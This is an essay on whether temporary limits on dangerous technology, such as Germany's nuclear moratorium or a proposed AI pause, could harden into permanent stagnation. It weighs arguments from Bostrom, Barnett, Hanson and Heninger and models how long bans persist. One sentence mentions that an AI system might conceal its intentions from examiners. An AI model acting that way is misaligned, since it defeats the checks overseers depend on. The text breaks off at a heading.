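# Could deliberate limits on dangerous technology lead to permanent stagnation?

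## What the worry claims and what would have to happen

Governments, and sometimes scientists, hold back technologies they judge dangerous. Some people who study the long-term future fear that such a limit could outlast the danger, spread to the whole world and end technological progress for good. Germany's handling of nuclear power is a small example of how this can begin. On 14 March 2011, three days after the accident at the Fukushima power plant in Japan, the German government declared a "nuclear moratorium". According to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, an official account from BASE, the federal office that oversees nuclear waste, the government set aside three months to reassess the safety of the country's reactors, and the seven oldest stood idle during that time. Those seven never restarted. On 30 June the German parliament voted to give up nuclear power, a law of August 2011 made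 the decision binding, and the last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023.

Part of this policy predated the moratorium. A 2002 law had already banned new plants and limited the lifetimes of existing ones, and a different government had extended those lifetimes as recently as December 2010. OSW's *It is official*, an analysis from a research centre in Warsaw, therefore dates the start of the phase-out to 2002. Even so, the three-month moratorium was followed directly by a ban with no end date.

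### Terms

Technological restraint is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a feasible technology that someone wants, or to develop or use it more slowly. Inventions that people dropped because nobody wanted them do not count. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt announced as temporary, with or without an end date. A ban is a prohibition with no announced end.

Restraint can also take the form of a de facto ban, in which an activity stays legal but the rules make it so expensive or uncertain that nobody undertakes it. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, sees something close to this in American nuclear power. Companies may build new plants, yet capacity has hardly grown since 1990, which he attributes in part to regulators' freedom to keep adding requirements. Precautionary regulation requires a developer to show that a technology is safe before it may be used.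 This adds delay and expense if developers can meet the standard of proof, but if they cannot, it works as a de facto ban, even if regulators did not intend one. Barnett expects a de facto ban on artificial intelligence (AI) if governments demand strict proof, because an AI system might conceal its intentions even from close examination. He doubts that anyone could supply such proof within decades.

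General stagnation is an end to technological progress across the economy, not just in one field. Germany closed its nuclear reactors, but that did not cause general stagnation, because its engineers can still improve medicines, software and solar panels.

Discussions of AI also often confuse a long delay with a permanent halt. Barnett puts the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10% and 50%, but by this he means legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable expiry date. He says explicitly that they need not last forever. His estimate is therefore of the chance of a long delay, not of a permanent halt, let alone general stagnation.

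In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excluded stifling cultural or religious eras, even global ones, as long as they end. People who live through such an era lose a great deal, but their descendants can still recover.

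For the people who live through it, however, a long delay can be as final as a permanent halt. Bostrom notes that many people now alive would like to see the benefits of a far more advanced civilisation. If a future is judged by whether those people get to take part in it, even a smooth transition eighty years from now counts as a disaster, because it comes too late for nearly all of them. He calls this a deep question about value and leaves it open. The more weight a reader gives to people alive today, the worse a pause of several decades looks, even if it has no chance of becoming permanent.

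### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to limit dangerous technology and the fear of permanent stagnation entered the debate separately. In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" in an article for the magazine *Wired*. He wanted to limit the development of technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered organisms and microscopic robots, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. In the terms above this is a ban, since Joy gave no end date, and it is a wide one because it covers research as well as the dangerous products. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies would be developed in any case and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. If he is right that they are inevitable, relinquishment could neither protect people from them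 nor lead to stagnation, because it would not stop their development.

Bostrom described the feared outcome two years after Joy's article. In one of his four classes of existential risk, "crunches", human life continues but humanity never develops into what he called posthumanity, a stage far beyond present human capacities. He listed several possible causes, including a misguided world government or "another static social equilibrium" that stops technological progress. For example, a religious or ecological fundamentalist movement could come to dominate the world. If advanced surveillance or mind control by then made its government safe against revolt, the halt might never end. He cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as a familiar picture of such a society.

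He added that a world government may not be necessary. Many regions have trouble building institutions that support growth, and in many places progress stopped or reversed for long periods. From this he inferred that progress may be less inevitable than it appears. That inference is modest, and the examples do not show that progress could halt worldwide. Those periods were local and most of them ended, often after contact with places where progress had continued, and there would be no such places if stagnation were global.

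This account gives the present worry only limited support. The halt Bostrom describes comes from an ideology that rejects further development, and he does not trace it to a safety measure that went on too long. He also thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction, and advised readers to keep them in mind without letting them dominate their thinking, unless technological and economic development slowed substantially.

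Bostrom recommends restraint in the same paper. He imagines that a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble objects atom by atom, and that its destructive uses are easier to develop than defences. He would then favour regulation that limits the machine's uses "temporarily but effectively" until defences exist, with thorough monitoring and, as a last resort, force against countries that refuse to join. He discusses this proposal and the static world government in separate sections. Together they raise the worry about restraint, because a worldwide monitoring system that can enforce a temporary limit could also help to keep a permanent one in place.

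In 2013 Bostrom revised his classes of existential risk and replaced crunches with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productive capacity and control over nature. He called one form plateauing, in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. The other forms involve a collapse of civilisation. Plateauing fits the worry about restraint best, since a world under a lasting ban could be peaceful and prosperous and still make no further technological progress.

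### Four conditions

A deliberate limit would lead to permanent general stagnation only if governments adopted it almost everywhere, it stayed in place after the reason for it had gone, it stopped progress in general, and nothing later reversed it. If any of these conditions were not met, there would be less harm, or none.

Adoption has to be nearly universal because one capable country outside the agreement can carry on alone, and others can then buy, copy or steal the results. Bostrom was sceptical that anyone could achieve this for a technology with large commercial potential. In a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, he thought it would be extremely hard to prevent every breach of a ban unless the technology needs rare materials or large factories. This concerned him because a single breach might be fatal if the technology is dangerous enough, but it also makes permanent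 stagnation less likely, since a ban that is breached does not hold humanity back forever. A ban could also be strict enough to drive out open commercial use but too loose to stop a secret military programme, in which case the world would forgo most of the benefits and keep much of the danger. The test of this condition is whether a worldwide ban could hold for centuries.

A limit outlasts its reason when the rule remains after the danger has gone or proved small. A ban that lasts as long as a real danger does, however long that is, is not evidence for the worry. People who expect rules to linger usually think there is a ratchet, meaning that restrictions are easier to add than to remove. The usual remedies are an exit condition, which ends a moratorium once a stated test is met, and a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The natural way to test the worry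 is to look at past bans and moratoria, though people often disagree about how to interpret them. Critics of Germany's nuclear phase-out may see a rule that survived both the alarm of 2011 and the energy shortage of 2022. BASE maintains that Russia's invasion of Ukraine strengthened the original case for closing the reactors, because it turned nuclear sites into military targets.

The limit must also stop progress in general. This could happen if most other fields come to depend on the forbidden technology, if prohibitions spread from one field to the next, or if enforcement requires control over tools that everybody uses, such as computers. None of these seems likely for a single weapon or a single type of aircraft. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is what makes the worry worth taking seriously, because its supporters expect it to speed up nearly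 every kind of research. Whether stopping AI would stop progress elsewhere is a separate question from how long a halt to AI would last.

Finally, the limit must never be reversed. This demands much more than a rule outlasting its reason by a few decades. Over several centuries governments fall, treaties lapse and public fears change, and a permanent halt has to survive every such opportunity for someone to start again. The only obvious mechanism comes from Bostrom, whose imagined world government has the technical means to prevent revolt. This condition, like universal adoption, therefore depends on whether anyone could maintain a worldwide ban for centuries.

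The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first condition multiplied by the probability of each later condition, given that the earlier ones have been met. If each of these four probabilities were one half, the product would be about 6%, and if each were one in ten, it would be one in ten thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, but a person can think each condition fairly plausible and still consider the outcome improbable. Anyone who regards permanent stagnation as comparable to extinction may still find 6% alarming.

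The four should be estimated together, though. A government strong enough to impose a limit on every country is probably also hard to overthrow, so universal adoption makes permanence more likely. Permanence also depends on the scope of the halt. If the world forbids one technology while every other field advances, better tools and wider knowledge tend to make the forbidden technology easier to build, and the authorities must keep tightening enforcement or let the ban fail. If progress stops everywhere, that pressure disappears. A permanent halt confined to one field may therefore be harder to sustain than either a temporary halt or general stagnation.

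### The arithmetic of persistence

A simple model helps in judging how long a restriction would have to last to count as permanent. Let the annual lifting rate, *h*, be the chance that a restriction still in force is lifted or collapses in a given year. If *h* is constant, the probability that the restriction is still in force after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

| Annual lifting rate | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Years until the chance of survival falls to one half |
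|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | practically zero | 14 |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% | 6,931 |

A ban with a 1% chance of ending each year will more likely than not last fifty years, but will almost certainly end within a thousand. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the ban has a better than one in three chance of lasting the full thousand years. Over the period for which there are records of modern technology bans, the two rates produce similar results. A ban is only about 1.6 times as likely to last fifty years at the lower rate as at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after seeing a ban last fifty years, put 61% on the lower rate and 39% on the higher, so fifty years of one ban's history is too little to reliably distinguish a long ban from a near-permanent one.

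Several bans together would be stronger evidence than one. The chance of ten independent bans all lasting fifty years would be 61% if each had a 0.1% chance of ending per year, and less than 1% if each had a 1% chance. Even this evidence would do little to distinguish a yearly rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Real bans are seldom independent, because the same governments and shifts in public mood affect many of them at once. A fair sample would also have to include the moratoria that ended quickly, which are easy to forget because nobody has argued about them for decades.

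The constant rate is an assumption, and the case for permanence depends on it more than on any figure in the table. If the rate stays constant at any value above zero, every ban ends eventually; a ban with a rate of 0.1% a year has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years. A ban can be permanent only if its rate keeps falling towards zero fast enough. Rules that survive may well become harder to remove, as the experts who could have revived the technology retire, the companies that would have lobbied for it are never founded, and a generation grows up knowing only the ban.

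Suppose a ban has a 5% chance of ending in each year of its first decade, and that this yearly chance halves every decade after that. The ban has a 37% chance of lasting fifty years and a 36% chance of never ending. A ban with a constant 2% chance of ending each year is almost as likely to last fifty years, at 36%, but has only about two chances in a billion of lasting a thousand. The yearly chance could also rise with time, as the accident that prompted a ban fades from memory or the technology becomes cheap enough to build in secret. Choosing between these patterns requires knowing why particular restrictions ended or survived, as well as how old they were.

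## The case that temporary restraint outlasts its purpose

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett distinguishes past moratoria that ended quickly from those that governments later turned into indefinite bans. He counts the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, among the short ones. But governments made the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests a treaty obligation in 1963, and moratoria on human cloning also became indefinite bans in many countries. Barnett thinks it unclear whether anyone will ever lift such bans unless they become impossible to enforce. He worries that a pause on AI could also become indefinite, even if its supporters wanted it to be short.

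### Three routes to a lasting halt

Barnett describes three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI openly, out of the kind of fear people now have of human cloning. They could announce a temporary pause and keep extending it, as he thinks Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium. Or their rules could amount to a ban, as he thinks they nearly do for American nuclear power. Only repeated extension is a direct risk of campaigning for a short pause. An open ban would be a different policy from the one campaigners asked for, and excessive rules could produce a halt that nobody had proposed.

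Barnett's estimate of 10–50% covers all three routes together, so it is not the chance that a short pause turns into a long one. He defines advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. He measures the delay of more than ten years from when such systems would have spread without restrictions, so a thirty-year ban on something engineers could not have built in that time anyway would not count. A twenty-year ban with a firm end date would not count either.

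He supports the range with the historical cases and a change he had noticed among people worried about AI risk, not with a calculation. Before 2022, hardly any of them were demanding immediate strict regulation, but by 2023 such demands were common. He expected the demands to grow as AI systems improved, but he did not claim to know where that would end.

He discusses a permanent halt separately and briefly. He suggests that if a world regime enforced a pause for centuries, its inhabitants might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable, though he does not find this particularly plausible.

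One critic replied to Barnett that strong restrictions on unsafe AI should last forever. He said this would not be a permanent halt, because companies could build any system once they had shown it to be safe. He compared it to a world that bans nuclear tests but still allows laboratory work on nuclear power. Barnett answered that he would be content with good permanent rules, but that a moratorium ordinarily means nobody builds the technology until the moratorium ends. Both could be right about the same law, because a permanent licensing rule becomes a ban in practice if no applicant ever meets its standard.

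### Who has the power to end a pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to arrive. In his models, the best course is often to move fast until the capability exists, then pause briefly before full use. He also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The last is that a moratorium its supporters presented as brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent.

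Some other items on the list could contribute to that outcome. Governments might build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and drift towards totalitarianism. A recession might follow, and people who have lost hope in growth might fight over what already exists. Poorly designed rules might add paperwork and slow useful applications without making anything safer.

About half the failures on the list, however, involve too little restraint. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. Work may move underground, to less cooperative states, or to military programmes that the rules exempt. Countries may sign an agreement and cheat, or the campaign for a pause may draw their attention to the strategic value of AI and speed up the race. If warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them may lose credibility,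 and AI companies may unite against safety researchers. Bostrom calls the possible failures "many and quite plausible" but puts no probability on any of them, so the list gives no reason to think that a pause is more likely to become permanent than to fail early.

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause by how likely each is to become permanent. The risk is lowest when a company that is ahead of its rivals spends its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause ends once a competitor catches up, though Bostrom notes that leads are currently only a few months. A moratorium by one government can last longer. He thinks officials who impose one for technical reasons are more likely to lift it than politicians who owe it to a mass movement against AI, because such a movement may make the very idea of superintelligence shameful. He sees the greatest risk in a strictly enforced international ban on all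 new frontier systems, since development could not continue anywhere. He worries less about a limited agreement, such as one under which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a set period and let inspectors check that the biggest computing centres are idle.

This ranking is based on reasoning about incentives, not a count of past cases, but the reasoning is sound within its limits. The same reasoning also shows that a pause rivals can end within months is safe from becoming permanent but of little use if the safety problem takes ten years to solve.

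In *This Time Is Always Different*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) writes that people have often blocked big changes in some region for a time, until outside forces removed the block. He knows of no case in which a committee with the power to delay a change until it seemed good later allowed it. Such committees have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". When a reader asked for an example, Hanson named nuclear energy. Another reader pointed out that hundreds of reactors are running, and he replied that the potential had been vastly larger.

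That reply weakens the claim from a technology being blocked to one growing less than it might have. The general claim is also too broad. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has exactly the power to wait until a product seems good enough, yet in most recent years it has approved around fifty new drugs. Hanson could answer that a new drug is a small change and that he meant large ones, but that would leave too few cases to prove much either way.

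A stronger objection from a reader is that Hanson's evidence on the harm of blocking change comes from regions that fell behind others, and a worldwide pause would leave no other regions to compare with. This weakens his argument about harm but strengthens his argument about how long a block would last, since no outside forces could end a worldwide one.

### Blame, interests and crises

According to an old argument about drug regulation, officials might keep a restriction that no longer does any good because lifting it exposes them to more blame than keeping it. If a regulator approves a drug that harms people, journalists find the victims and legislators ask who was responsible. But when patients die because she delayed a drug that would have saved them, their families seldom learn that a treatment was on its way. A regulator who wants to keep her job will therefore tend to wait too long.

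The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the losses from such caution in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman found that the yearly number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and he blamed the law. Critics objected that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries but considerably further in the United States, which suggests that the stricter rules contributed to the decline but that Peltzman had overstated their effect.

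These studies measure slower innovation under a demanding rule. They do not show that such a rule can't be relaxed, and later events at the FDA suggest that it can. In the late 1980s people with AIDS, who knew which drugs they were waiting for, demonstrated outside the agency. The victims of delay had become visible, which changed the regulator's incentives. The FDA created faster routes to approval, and a 1992 law let it charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. Review times roughly halved over the following decade.

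A halt to AI would have fewer identifiable victims. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill many of them. But patients can't demand a particular treatment that nobody has yet discovered, so a halt would face weaker pressure than the FDA did.

Restrictions also create supporters. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a rule gives ten companies a million dollars each and costs ten million customers two dollars each. Customers lose twice what the companies gain, yet each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while two dollars is too little to make writing a letter worthwhile for any customer. The political scientist Paul Pierson added in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that a policy can create the group that later defends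 it. His 1994 study of welfare cuts found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher reduced most social programmes far less than they had hoped, largely because so many voters had come to rely on them.

A halt to AI could acquire defenders in the same way. Inspectors would owe their jobs to it, and Barnett thinks people who fear for their own jobs might take over a pause that others started for safety. But Olson's argument also predicts strong opposition. The frontier AI companies are few and rich and would lose a great deal, and Olson expects such groups to organise well. Which side prevails probably depends on timing. A government that halts an existing industry faces owners, employees and customers who want it back. If it forbids a technology before anyone has built a business on it, the people who would have lobbied for it do not yet know that they would benefit.

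Robert Higgs, an economic historian, described how emergencies expand government in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). During a war or depression, citizens accept controls they would otherwise reject. When the emergency passes, officials give up many of the new powers but keep some, and the public has become used to a larger state. The next emergency begins from this higher level. After the Second World War, for example, the American federal government dropped most price controls and rationing within about two years, but New York still has some apartments under a system of rent control that descends from wartime rules. Their tenants are the kind of small group with much to lose that Olson described. Higgs therefore gives a reason to expect some part of an emergency halt to survive, but no reason to expect all of it to.

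### Rules that lead to more rules

The mechanisms so far explain why a rule might stay as it is. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, argues that regulation almost always leads to more regulation, because of the incentives to regulate and the suppression of information about what regulation does. The two can reinforce each other, since a shortage looks like a reason for another rule if nobody can see that an existing rule caused it. Lee illustrates his model with American health care and wants governments to count the likelihood of further rules against any new one. On this view, governments considering a one-year pause on AI should count against it part of the expected harm from any restrictions that might follow.

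Evidence of such growth across government is easy to find but hard to interpret. *Confronting Regulatory Inertia* (2024), from the Cicero Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, charts American federal restrictions from 1970 to 2019 by counting terms such as "shall", "must" and "may not" in the rules. It attributes the accumulation to the lack of any incentive to withdraw or even review old rules. A rising total shows that officials added restrictive language faster than they removed it, but not how long a typical prohibition lasts. The count also includes procedural requirements, so a rule that an agency must answer letters within thirty days counts as much as a ban.

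Slow procedure delays new restrictions as well as the removal of old ones, so it does not create a ratchet by itself. American agencies must consult the public and justify costs before they change a rule, and many legal scholars complain that this makes regulation rigid. Nielson (2023) points out that this rigidity has an advantage, because an agency that cannot change its rules quickly can issue "sticky regulations" that are hard to undo. A ratchet requires something that makes restrictions easier to add than to remove, and blame and organised interests may have this effect.

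AI itself might create that asymmetry. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), Hanson estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions with AI has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, with a range from threefold to thirtyfold. At the central rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in three years, and across his range it would cost between about $3.7 million and $3,700. A rule that covers a handful of companies today would therefore have to cover thousands of organisations a few years later to control the same systems. Hanson adds that no clear line separates AI from other software, and that agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology doesn't change. He fears that an AI regulator could end up supervising most computer hardware and software.

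Some advocates would regulate only the most powerful systems of the day and release older ones from control as the frontier moves. Hanson replies that this fails if the rules greatly limit the frontier, because it then stops moving and more and more organisations reach it. The logic holds, though this may happen more slowly than his numbers imply. The cost of answering questions with an existing AI system is different from the cost of building one, and both have fallen partly because companies kept doing the research that a pause would stop. Unlike the other arguments, Hanson's implies that restrictions could spread from one technology to many, because the rules must keep expanding to work. An ordinary ban that outlives its reason stays in its own field.

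### When lifting looks dangerous

Some obstacles to ending a halt would remain even if every official were honest and no one profited from delay. One is the standard of proof. Barnett doubts that anyone could meet it, so he expects that governments would extend a temporary AI pause by default. Hanson objects to the word "pause" because it implies that a solution is near, and he sees little sign of dramatic progress in controlling AI. He thinks the rules could last a long time if they stay in place for as long as regulators voice concern.

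A simple model in Bostrom's paper shows why strict proof of safety is hard to obtain. It assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% chance would pass ten tests in a row about 35% of the time, and one with a 1% chance would do so about 90% of the time. The safer system is therefore only 2.6 times as likely to pass all ten. A government that demanded near certainty would need many more tests, or better ones.

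Hanson argues that a ban on powerful AI may also prevent the research that could justify lifting it, because people learn to control things mostly by observing and handling examples. The ban would block that research completely only if it left nothing worth studying. A moratorium on training larger systems would leave researchers the existing ones, which is one reason Bostrom prefers a pause that begins after the crucial system exists. One of Hanson's readers also thought that nearly half the danger of an unregulated race came from careless mistakes, which companies could avoid by giving more thought to applying safety methods they already have. A pause that ended once they had done so could be short. How long a pause lasts therefore depends largely on whether ending it requires proof of safety or competent precautions. Bostrom warns that even sensible criteria may be hard to state precisely.

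A halt can also become more dangerous to lift the longer it lasts. Suppose governments forbid large training runs while chips and software keep improving. An overhang builds up, and when the ban ends, companies can train systems far beyond any that society has had time to get used to. Barnett argues that everybody can foresee this. Officials may therefore extend the ban, which enlarges the overhang and makes the next decision harder.

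He estimates that the price of computation halves every two to three years. He also cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halves about every nine months. The table uses a halving time of two and a half years for hardware prices and shows how much more a fixed budget could achieve after a pause.

| Length of pause | If only hardware improves | If hardware and algorithms both improve |
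|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 400 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 165,000 times |

The last column is close to a worst case. It assumes that researchers keep improving their methods at full speed even though the pause forbids them to try those methods at scale. If only hardware improves, the jump after ten years is much smaller, and governments could spread it out by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Barnett counts a very slow release as nearly equivalent to an indefinite halt, which is fair for a release that takes decades but not for one that takes two or three years.

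Bostrom offers no case in which a government kept a restriction because of an overhang, so this mechanism is still a prediction. It matters for permanence because it is one of the few that would make a restriction less likely to be lifted each year than the year before. But a growing overhang also gives anyone outside the agreement or willing to break it a larger reward for restarting. In the extreme case he mentions, a pause lasts until people can run dangerous systems on consumer hardware, and by then no government can control those systems.

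### Postponement without end

A government might sincerely intend to lift a halt and still never do so. In a footnote to the same paper, Bostrom suggests hyperbolic discounting as one cause. People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. His example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% per minute to explain that hesitation, which would be absurd for any other decision.

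A hypothetical official expects launching advanced AI to do 1 unit of harm on launch day, through risk and disruption, and to bring 5 units of benefit ten years later. She divides each by one plus the number of years until it arrives. Twenty years before the launch, the harm counts as 1/21, or about 0.05, and the benefit as 5/31, or about 0.16, so she approves the plan. On launch day, the harm counts as 1 and the benefit as 5/11, or about 0.45, so she postpones. Her preference switches about eighteen months before the launch. If she then sets a new date twenty years ahead, she will approve the plan again and change her mind again as that date approaches. An official who discounted the future by the same percentage every year would never reverse herself like this. The numbers are invented, but the reversal occurs whenever short delays are discounted heavily enough.

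Bostrom adds that postponement can be endless even without such inconsistency. This could happen if the people who decide were always of an age and state of health at which waiting a few decades was in their own interest. They would set a launch date thirty years away and intend to keep it. Thirty years later they would be old or dead, and a new group of the same age would hold power, with its own reasons to wait thirty years. The launch would never take place, even though each generation acted sensibly by its own standards.

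Psychologists have often measured steep short-term discounting in individuals, but that is weak evidence that a government would put off a decision for centuries. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such a delay, since somebody would launch first. He is more concerned about a single dominant power, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Both cases depend on discretion, because an official who must act once a stated test has been passed has less room to delay.

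### Lost skills

A long halt might also leave nobody able to resume the work. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers at the American weapons laboratories told them in interviews that much of what they knew was unwritten judgement, which new staff acquired over years of working next to experienced people. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, the bomb would be uninvented in a limited sense, because anyone who wanted it again would have to reinvent part of it.

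There is some historical evidence for this. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, but Britain still took almost six years from its decision in 1947 to its first test in 1952, about twice as long as the original American project. A more direct example is the United States, which set out to refurbish an old warhead and found that it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. The factory had closed, few records of the process survived, and most of the people who had run it were gone. Engineers spent years working out how to make the material again.

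Britain did get its bomb, however. The first inventors of a technology had no predecessors to learn from, so a later generation with the old papers and better tools should seldom need more effort than they did. Losing skills makes it harder to start again, but most of that loss happens in the first few decades, as the last practitioners retire. It can delay a restart, but it would not keep pushing the annual lifting rate towards zero over the centuries.

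How much expertise the AI field would lose in a halt depends on what the halt covered. Published papers and stored programs preserve a good deal of knowledge, and if companies continued to run and repair existing systems, their engineers would keep many of the relevant skills. The field would lose more if the ban also closed research groups, although improvements in ordinary computing would make up for some of the loss.

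### Competition and deregulation

The mechanisms differ in how much they depend on a single authority. Blame, lobbying and habits left over from a crisis can keep a rule in place in one country without help from abroad. Endless postponement, an exit condition that nobody can meet and fear of an overhang can also delay decisions in one country, but they produce a lasting worldwide halt only if the people who hesitate can stop everyone else. Barnett believes that holding a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. Without one, a country that restarted could become very rich, and the others would have to reconsider.

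Domestic support for a pause may also run out. *AI pause the case for ASAP* describes, and disputes, a common belief that advocates have a limited stock of "pausing credit", perhaps enough for a few months, and should save it until AI is more dangerous. People who hold this belief worry that the public will tire of a halt too soon, which could not be true of the same pause if Barnett is right.

Legislators do sometimes abolish rules that powerful groups defend. Shapiro's *The Impossibility of Legislative Regulatory Reform* is pessimistic about general attempts to reform regulation, and its full title also calls presidents' attempts futile, but the best-known American success concerned a single industry. From 1938 a federal board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Most large airlines liked the arrangement, and Olson's theory would predict that they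 could keep it. Congress nevertheless voted to end it in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control, and they charged much less than regulated airlines did for flights of similar length. Reformers could use this comparison to show passengers what the rules were costing them, and it helped persuade Congress. A worldwide halt to AI would leave no unregulated place for comparison, so people who wanted to end it would have to argue from benefits that nobody had yet seen.

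## The case that restraint stays confined to one field

Even a rule that nobody repeals may do little harm outside the field it covers. A ban on one technology could last a century while engineers in other fields went on improving medicines, aircraft and crops. The main defence of this view is *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay that Jeffrey Heninger wrote as a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-term effects of AI. Heninger accepts much of the argument about ratchets. He thinks regulators can pile up requirements until progress in a field stops, and he finds it plausible that this will happen to AI. But he denies that stopping progress in AI would require a global police state or cause the rest of society to stagnate.

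### The observer of 1978

Heninger asks what someone in 1978 would have thought if told that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. He admits in a footnote that this is not quite fair. Builders finished plants they had already begun, one as late as 2016, and they started work in 2013 on the reactor completed in 2023.

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. Instead, regulation made new plants uneconomical, and nuclear power levelled off at about a fifth. This happened without a nuclear war, an economic collapse, or a world authority on nuclear weapons exceeding its mandate, and other industries kept growing. Heninger thinks the rules probably slowed economic growth, but not catastrophically.

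He sees the same mistake in people who expect a long halt to AI to end in death or dystopia. Because they think AI will be enormously important, they assume that only something dramatic could stop it. He suspects that people in the San Francisco Bay Area overrate software, much as people in Detroit in 1950 would have overrated cars. The information sector, including traditional media, produces only 5.5% of American output. He expects plenty of progress without AI, such as in fusion power and space settlement.

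The story of the observer shows that a technology many people thought essential can stall without any upheaval. It is weaker as a guide to AI, because coal and gas plants could supply the electricity that the missing reactors would have produced. The 5.5% figure is also a poor measure of dependence, since electricity companies account for an even smaller share of output and almost every other industry would stop without them.

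### Why research might not move abroad

Heninger thinks that when one country halts a technology, its researchers seldom continue the work elsewhere. Most innovation in any industry comes from one or a few cities, and these clusters need investors, educated workers, the rule of law, a prospect of profit and a culture that welcomes new ideas. He argues that when regulation crushes a cluster, it typically does not re-form abroad. Countries that defy international rules tend to lack the conditions that innovators need.

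Nuclear power is again his main evidence. The American rules applied only in the United States, but he says countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970. An experimental Chinese molten-salt reactor, for instance, follows the design of one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. He also points to the covid pandemic, when Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Those vaccines worked less well, and he says this was because the best medical research had stayed in the West.

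Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes another cluster that is hard to copy. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. People in the industry told Nielsen that its lead is surprisingly difficult to reproduce, and he guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to do so. These people disagreed about the reason, so it is hard to know which other industries are as difficult to copy.

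Heninger's claim has at least one large counterexample. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics and political opponents from German universities, which were then among the best in the world for physics, and many of the dismissed physicists resumed their work in Britain and the United States. The dismissals targeted people rather than a technology, and the emigrants found strong universities willing to take them. Still, a research cluster can evidently move if an equally hospitable country will accept it. Heninger's claim is therefore most convincing when all the countries that could host the research adopt the limit. At least two countries, the United States and China, could host frontier AI research, so an American halt alone would not be enough to stop it.

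Heninger also argues that governments can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent its spread. Someone who copies a technology, unlike its inventor, already knows that it works and what it is good for, and can obtain designs and hire people with the right skills. For example, Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, writes in *Technically Lost* that the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952 spurred on the Soviet programme because it proved that such a bomb was possible.

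Maas mainly looked for technologies that people once had, then lost and never matched again. He found very few, among them the Electronium, an early electronic machine for generating music. Manufacturing skill is more fragile, as the loss of Fogbank showed, and can disappear in little more than a decade. When NASA engineers returned to the main engine of the Saturn V moon rocket in 2013, they had to redesign almost all of it, even though the agency had kept the original documents.

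A halt on AI development could prevent systems that nobody has built yet, but it would do little to stop existing ones from spreading. Heninger concedes that AI researchers can work remotely, that software is easy to send abroad, and that in simple economic models, whoever adopts powerful AI gains a large advantage. He replies that laws can apply to researchers as well as laboratories, and that training needs chips that only a few companies can make. He also says officials do not know that the economic advantage is real, only that someone is telling them so. This last argument was easier to make in 2023 and becomes weaker as companies earn more from AI.

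He adds that improvements in algorithms would slow sharply during a long pause because money and talent would leave the field. If so, the overhang after ten years would be much closer to the 16-fold increase from hardware alone than to the 165,000-fold worst case. Officials would then have less reason to fear ending the halt.

### Persuading each generation

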